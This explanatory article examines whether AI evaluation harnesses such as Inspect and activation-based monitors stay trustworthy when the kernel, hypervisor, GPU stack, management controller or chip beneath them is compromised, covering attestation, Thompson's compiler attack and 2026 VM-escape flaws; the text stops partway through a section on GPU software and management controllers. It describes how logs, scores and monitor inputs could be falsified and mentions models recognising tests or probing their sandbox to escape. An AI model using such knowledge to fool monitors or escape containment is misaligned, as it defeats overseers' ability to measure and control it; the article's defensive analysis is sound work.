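# Can AI evaluation and monitoring tools be trusted when the software beneath them may be compromised?

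## What lies beneath an evaluation or monitoring tool?

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run evaluations to find out what a model can do. An evaluation harness is the program that gives the model tasks, collects its answers and computes the score. A monitor is a program or device that watches a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state while it runs. Most of these tools are ordinary software. They run on an operating system, often inside a virtual machine, on a server with its own chips and firmware (low-level software that is stored on a device and runs before or beneath the operating system). All the data a tool handles passes through these layers, so whoever controls one of them can feed the tool false data or alter its records after it writes them.

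Inspect, a widely used evaluation harness, is a clear example of this dependence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released it as open-source software in May 2024, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, now rely on it. Inspect is only the top layer of what a serious evaluation needs. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, divides the rest of the work into isolating untrusted code, managing and auditing calls to model providers, giving researchers machines and data, and hosting very large models on supercomputers. The technical layers beneath each of these kinds of work look much the same.

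### From the model server down to the chip

Inspect sends prompts to a separate model server and waits for text in reply. According to AISI, the server can belong to any of more than 20 commercial providers, or the tester can run the model locally with software such as vLLM or SGLang. A local server relies on a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, which turns a model's description into arithmetic on a chip. Whoever controls the server can read every prompt and answer, reply from a different model than the one requested, return a stored answer from an earlier run, or slow the replies until tasks time out. A remote provider also has its own version of every layer below the server, and the tester usually can't inspect any of them.

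Many evaluations let the model run commands, usually inside a container for safety. A container is a set of isolated processes that shares its machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full rights over memory, files and devices. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as operating system virtualization combined with software packaging. Inspect stays outside the container and sends commands in, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, the code of tools and scorers runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work that this code explicitly sends to the container runs inside it. An attacker who controls the container can therefore falsify, delay or replay the output of a command and read any file the tester has put inside, but this does not by itself give them control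 of the scorer. The shared kernel is the barrier between the container and the scorer. AISI warns that Inspect checks whether Docker, the usual container software, has the features Inspect needs, but not whether the security updates are installed.

The harness runs on its machine's kernel, which can read the memory of every process, including passwords and answer keys. The kernel can also change any file, set the clock, and drop or repeat network messages. Because the harness can access its files only through the kernel, re-reading a log does not test whether the kernel is compromised.

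In a data centre this kernel usually runs in a virtual machine. The physical machine and its controlling software are the host, the virtual machine is a guest, and the hypervisor is the software that divides the host among guests. According to *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), hypervisors isolate guests from one another, decide which guest may use which device, execute certain commands on a guest's behalf, and start, pause, copy and restore whole guests. Because a hypervisor allots a guest's memory, it can also read or rewrite that memory. It can pause a guest in the middle of a test or restore an earlier snapshot, and the software inside may have no record of the gap. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, while others run on top of a conventional operating system, whose kernel then has the same powers. The breach that security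 engineers fear most is a virtual machine escape, in which code inside a guest gains control of the host. Chandramouli names design faults in the hypervisor and bad device drivers as possible causes.

Drivers, the programs through which a kernel operates devices, deserve their own place in the stack because of the graphics processor, or GPU, which does most of a model's arithmetic. The GPU's driver and firmware can read a model's weights and intermediate values, return altered results, or supply an old block of memory in place of a new one. Devices like the GPU can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. Chandramouli warns that a guest that directly controls such a device can direct those transfers at memory belonging to other guests or to the hypervisor. A hardware unit can restrict the transfers, but only if a firmware setting enables it. The isolation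 that the hypervisor provides therefore depends partly on a setting in a layer it does not control.

A server's management controller is a small separate computer on the circuit board that lets administrators work on the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and stays active even when the server is shut down, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023). The controller's firmware has access to all the server's resources, according to official guidance reported in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. An intruder who takes over the controller can disable the checks on what software the machine starts and can manipulate data on any attached disk, NSA (2023) warns. The intruder could therefore alter an evaluator's logs, change the operating system at the next restart, or cut the power at a chosen moment.

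The lowest layer is the processor. A fault or a deliberate backdoor in it can affect every reading, record and secret in the layers above, and software that runs on the processor is poorly placed to detect the problem. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) count the hardware manufacturer among the parties whose honesty matters, because it controls the design and the supply chain.

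### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a given security claim. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry, defines it more formally as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, "including hardware, firmware, and software", that together enforce a security policy. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it. The component may not be secure, as TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* points out. Besides sound code, the base needs protection against tampering and correct settings from the people who configure it, as noted in ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary.

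The base depends on the claim, so two claims about one machine can have quite different bases. Chandramouli's guidance is about protecting guests from each other, so it assumes that the hardware and the isolating part of the hypervisor are sound and treats everything inside a guest as untrusted, including the guest's kernel. Under that assumption, a monitor that runs in the same guest as the model it watches is also untrusted. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a special hypervisor for holding dangerous models. Its stated base is larger and consists of the hypervisor, purpose-built chips, physical safeguards such as devices that disconnect network cables, and the detector that decides whether the model is misbehaving. Human administrators are only partly trusted and must vote on important decisions.

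### What the tool needs, and who might interfere

An evaluation needs three things from the layers below, and they can fail separately.

An evaluation or monitoring tool must give correct readings, and it can fail to do so even without an attacker. For example, Inspect's built-in containers limit a command's output to 10 megabytes by default. If the output is longer, they keep the end, discard the beginning and still report success, so AISI tells users not to count on getting an error message.

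An evaluation or monitoring tool's records must be complete. If a model solves 60 out of 100 tasks and somebody deletes 20 of the failures from the log, the score rises from 60% to 75%, even though every remaining record is true. Ordinary bugs can have a similar effect. A recent list of fixes from AISI includes one for truncated logs that Inspect had read as empty without raising an error.

An evaluation or monitoring tool must keep some information secret, including answer keys, passwords and sometimes the fact that a test is under way. In one experiment, an agent worked out that it was in a test environment from the way AISI had deployed it and what it knew about AISI's work. AISI regards this as a threat to validity because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in normal use. A hypervisor that only reads memory breaks this secrecy requirement, even though it leaves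 the score intact.

The newest potential source of interference is the model under test. It starts near the top of the stack, typically with permission to run commands in a container, and would have to break through to the layers below. AISI says that agents might in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and that it is considering defences. Mickens and colleagues go further and assume that the model actively studies its enclosure in order to escape.

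The machine's operator, by contrast, starts with full access. The operator may be a cloud company, or it may be the developer whose model is being evaluated, which has an obvious interest in the result. Public evaluators do not always own their machines either. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has looked for outside firms to host the openly released models it tests. Nothing suggests that such firms would cheat, but a claim that has to hold against the operator must leave out of its base every layer the operator controls, which is nearly all of those described above.

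An outside intruder can start with almost any level of access. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by four levels, from lowest to highest: remote use of the software; privileged control of an operating system, hypervisor or firmware; the ability to observe and influence hardware through commands; and physical possession of the machine. An intruder at the lowest level who steals an administrator's password moves immediately to the second. A model that found the password would do the same.

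### One score, followed to the log

AISI's documentation contains a toy evaluation in which a container holds a file named bar.txt. The task is to say whether a file of that name exists in the current directory, and the correct answer is "Yes".

Inspect sends the question to the model server, which could substitute another model or another answer. The model calls a tool to list the directory. Inspect's tool code, running in the evaluation process, passes the command into the container and gets back a list of files. If someone controls the container or the kernel below it, the list may omit bar.txt. The model then answers "No" based on that list and scores zero, and the transcript looks as if the model made a mistake.

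Suppose that the list is accurate and the model answers "Yes". The scorer compares that answer with the target. The answer, the target and the resulting score are now in the evaluation process's memory, which the guest's kernel, the hypervisor and the hardware can all access. Inspect then writes a log with the input, output, target and score of each task, by default to a "logs" folder in the working directory. The kernel, the hypervisor and the management controller may each be able to alter the disk that holds this folder.

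Someone can change a stored score without breaching the system. AISI's *Log Files* documents functions for opening, editing and saving a log, which testers sometimes need to correct a faulty scorer. The proper editing function keeps the old value and records the editor's name and a reason. This history helps honest colleagues, but because it is stored in the same file as the score, it does little to stop dishonest changes by someone with permission to write to the file.

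An auditor with the model provider's cooperation could catch tampering on the tester's machine by comparing Inspect's records with the provider's. For most large commercial providers, Inspect records identifiers that point to specific requests in the provider's systems. By default it keeps the raw exchange with the model server only for the first few calls and for calls that fail, though a setting makes it keep every exchange. The comparison is useless if the provider is the one who cheated, and a model that the tester hosts locally has no second set of records unless somebody creates one.

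### One activation, followed to an interpretability tool

Some monitors use interpretability tools, which infer what a model is representing from its activations. An activation is a set of numbers that one layer of a neural network produces while processing a piece of text. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 8,192 bytes.

The GPU computes the vector and stores it in its own memory. Mickens and colleagues describe a typical service in which GPUs do most of the computation, while ordinary processors direct the work, move data in and out of GPU memory, and manage its caches of intermediate values. To read the vector, the tool calls the framework, which must select the right layer and word. A compromised framework could supply a neighbouring vector instead. The GPU driver then arranges a transfer into the server's main memory. The hypervisor and the hardware unit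 that restricts transfers determine where the bytes land, and the guest's kernel makes that memory available to the tool. The tool then computes its reading, perhaps a weighted sum that it compares with a threshold, and writes the result to a log that has all the weaknesses described above.

Any of these layers could alter the monitor's copy of the activation without changing the original. The model would still use the true values and give its usual answer, so its behaviour would not reveal that the monitor had received something else. Replaying a harmless vector from an earlier run would be just as hard to detect, because that vector is also valid. Someone who reads the transcript may notice a wrong score, but nobody can tell by looking at 4,096 numbers that they belong to a different sentence. Recomputing the activation on a second machine, from the same weights and text, would expose a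 crude substitution, provided the same adversary does not control that machine.

### How six good layers add up

Suppose that a result depends on six layers, say the model server, the guest's kernel, the hypervisor, the GPU driver, the management controller and the chip. Suppose also that each is sound with probability 0.99 and that they fail independently. The chance that all six are sound is 0.99^6, or about 0.94. Six layers that each look nearly certain leave roughly a 6% chance that something underneath the result is wrong. (The 0.99 is an illustration and not a measurement. At 0.95 per layer the answer would be about 0.74.)

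The layers beneath a tool are probably not independent of one another. One administrator's password may give access to several layers, and one supplier may write both the driver and the firmware. An attacker who controls a lower layer can often control the ones above it, as when a compromised hypervisor rewrites the guest's kernel. Banerjee and colleagues argue that attackers gain most by combining weaknesses across layers. In their example, an attacker starts with a hostile prompt, exploits a bug in a software library, and ends by altering the model's weights in memory.

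Dependence between layers hardly changes the figure of 0.94. If each layer fails with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one fails is between 0.01 and 0.06, however the failures are related. The chance that none fails is therefore between 0.94 and 0.99, and assuming independence gives a result near the bottom of that range. Dependence matters more for backups. Two monitors in different layers, each compromised with probability 0.01, would both be compromised only once in 10,000 cases if they were independent. If a single stolen password defeats both, the figure can be as high as one in 100.

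## Can a tool tell that the layer beneath it is compromised?

An evaluation harness can't reliably detect a compromised kernel by checking its own machine before each run, because the check, like re-reading a log, depends on that kernel. The harness might compute a hash of its program files (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes) and start only if the hash matches a published value. But a compromised kernel can give the check clean copies of the files while running altered ones, or change the result of the comparison. A second check on the first doesn't help, because both run on the same kernel.

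The same reasoning applies to any self-check. A program's verdict depends on its instructions and the data it receives. If the layer below executes all the instructions and supplies all the data, it can make the program reach the same verdict as on a clean machine, so a pass is weak evidence that the layer is sound. A self-check may still reveal a compromise if the deception is too difficult to keep up or if some evidence comes from outside the platform.

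### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) applied this reasoning to the compiler, the program that translates source code into the executable code a machine runs. He described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login program and made the translated version accept a password that Thompson knew. The second recognised the compiler's own source code and put both additions into the new compiler. After installing this compiler, Thompson could delete the additions from its source code. Anyone who then read the source would find nothing wrong, but anyone who recompiled it would get another corrupted compiler, because the installed one would put the additions back.

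Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself, however carefully you read its source. He used a compiler for his attack, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the processor's microcode, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, and that somebody noticed it because of a small error that made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. This account is second-hand and may not be accurate.

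### A hidden hypervisor and its traces

In *SubVirt*, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) built two prototypes of a malicious hypervisor that an intruder with administrator rights could install beneath an existing Windows XP or Linux system. The original system then ran as a guest. The hypervisor could read every keystroke, network packet and block of memory in the guest, but the guest's security software could not read the hypervisor's files or memory. King and colleagues also defeated an existing program for detecting virtual machines by falsifying the answer it received.

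The prototypes did leave traces. The Linux machine took 53 seconds to start before the attack and 74 seconds to restart after it, and the Windows machine went from 23 seconds to 54. The hypervisor and its supporting software used roughly 3% of the memory. King and colleagues noted that a detector inside the guest could time a task against a clock that the hypervisor doesn't control, such as the user's wristwatch. They still preferred to check from beneath the hypervisor, for example by unplugging the machine and starting it from a clean disk.

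Also in 2006, a group of Polish security experts claimed that their own hidden hypervisor, Blue Pill, was undetectable. The blog post *Virtualization Rootkit Wars* (2007) recounts how American experts challenged them to a public test the following year. In *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues answered such claims in general, arguing that a hypervisor can run ordinary software perfectly well and still be easy to tell apart from real hardware, and that removing the differences is impractical.

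Some of the differences are in the apparent hardware. VMware's virtual machines always presented the same old Intel chipset, so a guest could appear to have two AMD processors on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. Other differences arise because the hypervisor and the guest share the processor. For example, the hypervisor takes up some of the entries in the processor's small cache of memory-address translations. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measures the size of this cache, which appears smaller when a hypervisor is present. Timing can differ too, because some memory accesses can take up to about a thousand times as long when the hypervisor has to intervene.

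A hypervisor can slow the guest's clock to hide these delays, but the guest can also compare how long two operations take, one that needs the hypervisor and one that doesn't. To make every such comparison look right, the hypervisor would have to simulate the machine cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that this would slow the machine by a factor of around 25,000, so one second of work would take almost seven hours. The guest can then use any message from the network as an outside clock, and the discrepancy grows as the hypervisor spends more time hiding.

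Their argument covers only a hypervisor that hides passively. They set aside one that tampers with the detector, because the attacker would have to know the detector in advance. That is a fair reason to exclude tampering when the test is new or secret, but not when it is a self-check in an open-source harness such as Inspect, whose code an attacker can study beforehand.

### Why finding a hypervisor proves little in a cloud

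On a desktop computer that should have no hypervisor, defenders can expose a malicious one by detecting any hypervisor at all. Garfinkel and colleagues thought this made hidden hypervisors a poor choice for attackers, because detecting a hypervisor is much easier than finding out whether the trusted computing base is compromised. The test doesn't work on a rented cloud machine, which has a hypervisor even when nothing is wrong. An honest hypervisor produces the same odd hardware, missing cache entries and delays as a malicious one.

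To help a cloud tenant, a test would have to distinguish the provider's normal hypervisor from an altered copy of it, not just detect a hypervisor. Suppose that one cloud host in 1,000 has a malicious hypervisor, and that a test detects 99% of all hypervisors, normal or malicious. After a positive result, the chance that the host's hypervisor is malicious is still one in 1,000. An alteration to the hypervisor may also be small, since King and colleagues needed to change only 60 lines of the virtual keyboard's code to capture every keystroke. And the tenant rarely knows how fast the unaltered hypervisor would run on the same hardware, with the same neighbours competing for it.

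Garfinkel and colleagues expected virtual machines to become so common that malicious software would have to run on them too. Because they did become common, an evaluator who rents machines now learns little from detecting one. The evaluator needs to know which hypervisor is running, and timing tests are a poor way to find out.

### A second compiler as an outside check

Thompson's attack depends on a corrupted compiler being used to build each new one. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) breaks this chain by using an unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer had briefly described the idea in a 1998 post, and Wheeler's dissertation added a formal proof and public demonstrations.

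Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and the unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, A's developers say that they built it by compiling S with a compiler that itself came from S. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, will contain different bytes from A, because T translates in its own way. But if T is sound, B behaves as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to produce C.
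3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden additions, A and C should be identical, because both were produced from the same input by a compiler that follows S. If A contains a hidden addition that T did not pass on to B, A and C will differ. If the developers built A with a different or older compiler, the tester also needs that compiler's source code.

The method assumes that T handles the programming language in the way S requires, and that the compiler S describes always produces the same output from the same input. T may contain errors or even malicious code, as long as these do not affect this compilation. The tester must also trust the system that runs the compilations and compares the results. Finally, the file under test must be the one the machine runs. This brings back the original problem, because a compromised operating system could show the tester a clean file and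 run a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from storage, or widening the test to include the operating system and everything else that runs at startup.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. GCC failed the comparison at first because its build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. After Wheeler corrected this, the files matched exactly. A mismatch therefore shows that some assumption is false but not which one. If the files match, the executable corresponds to its source. The source may still contain a backdoor, but reviewers can look for it there.

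This is a good answer to Thompson for compilers, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler a tester might choose, in the same way and in advance. It is a weaker answer for hardware. Wheeler thought the method could in theory extend to chips, but chips are much harder to compare than files, and manufacturers keep many details of their designs secret.

### Recording the boot in hardware

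The outside clock and the second compiler are useful because the suspect platform doesn't control them. Measured boot relies on a similarly independent component inside the machine, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a secure processor that stores keys and has 24 registers for recording what the machine loads. It can be a separate chip or part of the main processor.

*TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes how the record builds up from a root of trust, the component that everyone has to assume is correct and from which the other checks start. In measured boot, this is the first code that runs. It computes a hash of itself, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM. It then measures the next component before letting it run. Each component does the same for its successor, through the firmware and the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) to the kernel.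 A malicious component is therefore on record before it can act. Measured boot still lets it run, whereas verified boot, a related method, checks digital signatures and normally halts if one is invalid.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a TPM register. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by this rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

PCR stands for platform configuration register. H is a hash function (SHA-256 in the version in *TPM-Attest* (2026)), and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Later software can add to the record but can't remove anything. To restore the clean-boot value, that software would have to find an input that hashes to one particular 256-bit value, which would take around 2^256 attempts.

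Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check this record. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual terms. The attester is the machine being examined, the verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on that judgment. In an evaluation, the relying party might be a regulator who receives the score.

The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using an attestation key that cannot leave the chip, and the signed result is called a quote. The verifier must also check that the key belongs to a real TPM, because a program could imitate one. *Peacock* (2026) explains that each TPM has a separate endorsement key with a certificate. The verifier encrypts a secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it, and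 the next quote has to incorporate the secret.

The registers hold only hashes, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each entry with a list of known components. The expected values come from whoever is responsible for the software, often the manufacturer, according to *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft procedure for network equipment.

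The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old quote from a clean machine, but only if the verifier checks the nonce. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, accepted old quotes as current. He demonstrated the fault in one of its two TPM schemes, using a TPM emulated in software, and found the same omission in the other scheme's code. A small change fixed the scheme he tested. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 (RATS) Architecture Alignment* (2025), a design record for a toolkit that governs AI agents, also lists a freshness nonce among the missing pieces.

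### A boot with one altered component

A toy version of the update rule multiplies the old register value by 37, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000, and the machine loads its firmware, bootloader and kernel in that order. In the second boot below, an intruder has altered the bootloader, so its measurement changes from 275 to 906.

| Component | Measurement, clean boot | Register, clean boot | Measurement, altered boot | Register, altered boot |
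|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 275 | 519 | 906 | 150 |
| Kernel | 638 | 841 | 638 | 188 |

The expected value is 841, but the verifier receives a signed quote of 188. An accurate event log lists 412, 906 and 638. Recalculating from these numbers gives 188, which matches the quote, and the verifier can determine that 906 matches no known bootloader's measurement. If the intruder changes 906 to 275 in the log, the recalculation gives 841, which does not match the quote. The verifier rejects the machine in both cases, but it cannot tell from the false log which component changed.

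In the altered boot, the unchanged kernel measurement is weak evidence that the kernel is intact, because the intruder's bootloader took that measurement and could have reported 638 for any kernel. The bootloader could not remove its own measurement, 906, because the firmware had submitted it before the bootloader ran. Under the toy rule, it could still avoid detection by submitting 291 in place of the kernel's measurement, which brings the register back to 841, and then falsifying the log. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute value is computationally infeasible.

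An intruder who controls the firmware from the start doesn't need to search. The firmware can submit 412, 275 and 638 regardless of what the machine loads, and the TPM will sign 841. The reliability of the whole record therefore depends on the code that takes the first measurement.

### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote covers only what the system measured. Lacko and Švenda tested these measurements on systemd, the program that starts services on most major versions of Linux. They ran it in virtual machines with a software TPM, started each system version 1,000 times, and intercepted every message to the TPM. Their records agreed with the event logs, but some measurements were in separate files, so a verifier who asked only for the main log could not account for all the register values. One measurement had existed since 2016, but systemd's documentation did not mention it until 2021.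 Interception also cannot reveal a component that the system never measures, because the TPM receives no message about it, and the quote and the log still agree.

A correct measurement identifies a component but doesn't show whether it is free of flaws. A kernel with a serious security flaw still produces its expected value at every boot, so the verifier will accept it until somebody removes that value from the list. A corrected kernel produces a different value, which somebody must add to the list before the verifier will accept it.

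Boot measurements also go out of date. If a machine boots cleanly at nine o'clock and an intruder takes over its kernel at ten, a quote at eleven can still contain the nine o'clock values. The fresh nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements may be hours or months old. *PRA-TLS* (2026) therefore separates evidence about the boot from evidence about the running program. In its design, a background program computes a new hash of the application's code whenever the verifier requests one. This can expose a change to the application, but the background program runs on the kernel, so an intruder who has taken over the kernel since the boot could falsify the new hash, as with the harness's self-check.

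Attestation still requires trust, but Sokolov says it moves the trust assumptions, in his case to the hardware vendor and an independent verifier. The vendor must build the TPM correctly and certify only genuine keys, and the verifier must apply the right list of expected values. Anyone who obtains a certified attestation key can sign a false quote, and researchers have forged attestations from some kinds of protected hardware. Lacko and Švenda cite earlier work in which attackers reset certain TPMs without restarting the machine and then submitted fabricated measurements.

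A cloud tenant's TPM may be virtual. The hypervisor then carries every message between the guest and its TPM, which let Lacko and Švenda record the measurements from outside the guest. They assumed an honest hypervisor. A malicious one could change the messages, so a quote from a virtual TPM cannot by itself show that the hypervisor is sound. The tenant also needs evidence from physical hardware about the hypervisor the host loaded.

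## How have these lower layers failed in practice?

A host can pass every check described above and still be open to attack, because measured boot identifies software but doesn't show whether that software has flaws. In 2026 researchers published several flaws in Linux that let an attacker escape from a virtual machine, and two of them were more than 15 years old.

Most of the flaws were in KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. Google Cloud and Android both rely on it, according to The Hacker News (2026). A KVM host also runs a separate program that gives each guest virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. QEMU is a common choice. Amazon's open-source Firecracker is much smaller and runs lightweight guests called microVMs. An attacker who takes over such a program at first gets only the rights of that process on the host. A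 flaw in KVM itself is worse because it can give the attacker the rights of the host's kernel.

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found the first three flaws in this table, and Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai found the fourth.

| Flaw | Component | In Linux since | Fixed in the main version | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM's memory management on Intel and AMD | August 2010 | 19 June 2026 | Administrator rights in a guest, and nested virtualization |
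| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM's interrupt handling on Arm | April 2024 | 5 June 2026 | Administrator rights in a guest |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM's memory management on Intel and AMD | July 2020 | 21 July 2026 | Administrator rights in a guest, and nested virtualization |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | The host kernel's network code | 2008 | 14 October 2026 | Code running in a guest (sources disagree about the rights it needs) |

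### Three flaws in KVM

Januscape is a flaw in the code that KVM uses to keep track of a guest's memory. Kim's public demonstration crashes the host, which stops every other guest on the machine. He says he also has an unreleased exploit that runs commands on the host with full administrator rights. A crash would visibly interrupt an evaluation, but an intruder who quietly took over the host could read the answer keys and rewrite the scores.

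There is good indirect evidence that the unreleased exploit works. Kim submitted Januscape to kvmCTF, Google's programme that rewards people who break KVM under controlled conditions. Google (2024) offered $250,000 for a full escape and $20,000 for a crash. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the higher sum, so it presumably saw more than a crash. In July, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks using the flaw.

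The fix was one line of code. On 4 July it reached the older Linux versions that the maintainers still support, but two days later some releases of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, were still vulnerable. For operators who can't update, *CVE-2026-53359*, an advisory from the Linux supplier Red Hat, recommends turning off nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Most machines that don't use this feature never run the faulty code. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that this is why the code received so little review for 16 years.

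ITScape affects only hosts with Arm processors. The flaw is in KVM's emulation of an interrupt controller, the hardware that tells a processor when a device needs attention. Kim describes it in *ITScape* as the first known exploit to take an attacker from guest to host under KVM on Arm. His published version runs in an emulated machine and would need adapting to attack a real cloud. The flaw doesn't depend on nested virtualization, so turning that off does not help. CIQ's *Mitigating ITScape (CVE-2026-46316 and CVE-2026-46317) on Rocky Linux 9 and 10 (arm64)* also covers a second flaw in KVM on Arm, and warns that a kernel with one fix may lack the other.

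Zapscape is in the same memory code as Januscape but has a different cause. Kim demonstrates the attack on Linux 7.1.3, the version that brought the Januscape fix to users on 4 July, so an operator who installed that update the same day was still exposed to Zapscape. An operator who had turned off nested virtualization instead was safe from attacks by guests through either flaw. On Intel processors, Zapscape also needs a particular combination of memory settings (Kim, *Zapscape*), so it threatens fewer machines there. The maintainers had already fixed another flaw in this code in May, which makes three in about three months, and Kim expects more.

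### Virtual machines inside rented ones

Many evaluators need nested virtualization. A machine rented from a cloud company is usually a virtual machine already, so an evaluator who wants to give a model its own virtual machine has to run a hypervisor inside the rented one. Processors have special instructions for running virtual machines, but the cloud company's hypervisor controls them, so the evaluator's hypervisor can use them only if the cloud company's hypervisor emulates them. If the cloud company doesn't offer this, the evaluator has to use containers, emulate a whole processor in software (which is slow), or rent an entire physical machine.

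Nesting makes memory management harder. Suppose the model's virtual machine stores data on page 5 of its memory. The evaluator's hypervisor maps that page to page 12 of the rented machine, and the cloud company's hypervisor maps page 12 to page 30 of the physical memory. The processor can translate addresses by itself for one level of virtual machine. For two levels, KVM has to work out the combined mapping from 5 to 30, store it in its own table, and update the table whenever the evaluator's hypervisor moves a page. KVM does this with its older memory code, which contained both Januscape and Zapscape.

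To use either flaw, an attacker needs control of the rented machine's kernel. A model in the inner virtual machine doesn't start with that control, so it would have to break out first. Other customers of the cloud company are a more immediate danger. Anyone who rents a virtual machine on the same physical server normally has administrator rights on that machine, and if the machine offers nested virtualization, they could attack the shared host without touching the evaluator's machine. The evaluator can't fix this by updating its own rented machine, because only the cloud company can update the host.

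However, if an evaluator owns the server and gives the model administrator rights in an ordinary guest with nested virtualization on, the model already meets both conditions for Januscape. The evaluator loses nothing by turning nested virtualization off unless the tasks themselves involve virtual machines.

### A flaw in the host's network code

PwnEscape was a flaw in the host kernel's code for IPv4, the older of the two main internet protocols, rather than in a hypervisor. The host's kernel usually handles the packets when a guest sends data over a network. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced the flaw back to 2008. Yibelo found it during a contest held by Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, Vercel runs the microVMs on physical servers it rents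 from Amazon, and it paid Yibelo $50,000.

The people who found the flaw read small pieces of the host's memory on Vercel's production servers, but they took full control of a host only on their own lab machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. The leak alone would be serious for an evaluator, since the host's memory may contain passwords, answer keys or another customer's data. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* found no confirmed attacks. It says an attacker needs no special rights in the guest, while Clubic says the attacker does need them. According to iTnews, the Linux kernel's security team gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some rights inside the guest.

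Amazon Web Services (AWS) said on 15 October that PwnEscape did not affect EC2, which rents out machines, or Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code and containers. The leak on Vercel's servers did happen on EC2 machines, but the vulnerable kernel was probably Vercel's responsibility, because a customer who rents a whole physical machine chooses its host kernel. An evaluator who rents a physical machine to avoid nested virtualization takes on the same responsibility.

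For the full takeover, Yibelo ran Firecracker with administrator rights and without its jailer, a companion program that restricts what Firecracker can do on the host. iTnews notes that production systems are not meant to run this way. With the jailer in place, an attacker who took over Firecracker would have far fewer rights. The jailer may not be a complete defence, though, because the host's kernel enforces its restrictions, and pwn.ai reported that it could also change small parts of that kernel's memory in the lab.

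Operators have to install a new kernel on the host and restart it. By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels, but SUSE and Ubuntu had not finished releasing theirs. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, calls it an additional safeguard and plans a broader check of the information that guests attach to their packets.

PwnEscape shows that a small hypervisor can have a large trusted computing base. Firecracker is small, but it relied on the very large Linux kernel to deliver its guests' packets. Even a hypervisor mathematically proven correct would have the same weakness if it did this. Small programs also have flaws of their own. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* describes one in Firecracker that could let a guest with administrator rights crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Hypervisors that don't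 use Linux are vulnerable too. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May, a team from STARLabs SG broke out of VMware's ESXi hypervisor and reached other customers' machines, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3M Paid* (2026).

### GPU software and management controllers

Two flaws from 2025 were in parts of the stack that evaluators are less likely to think about. One of them, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. A tester who runs a local model in a container may well depend on this toolkit. An attacker who got a hostile container to run on an affected machine could run code on the host with elevated privileges, without touching a hypervisor. NVIDIA released a fix in July 2025.

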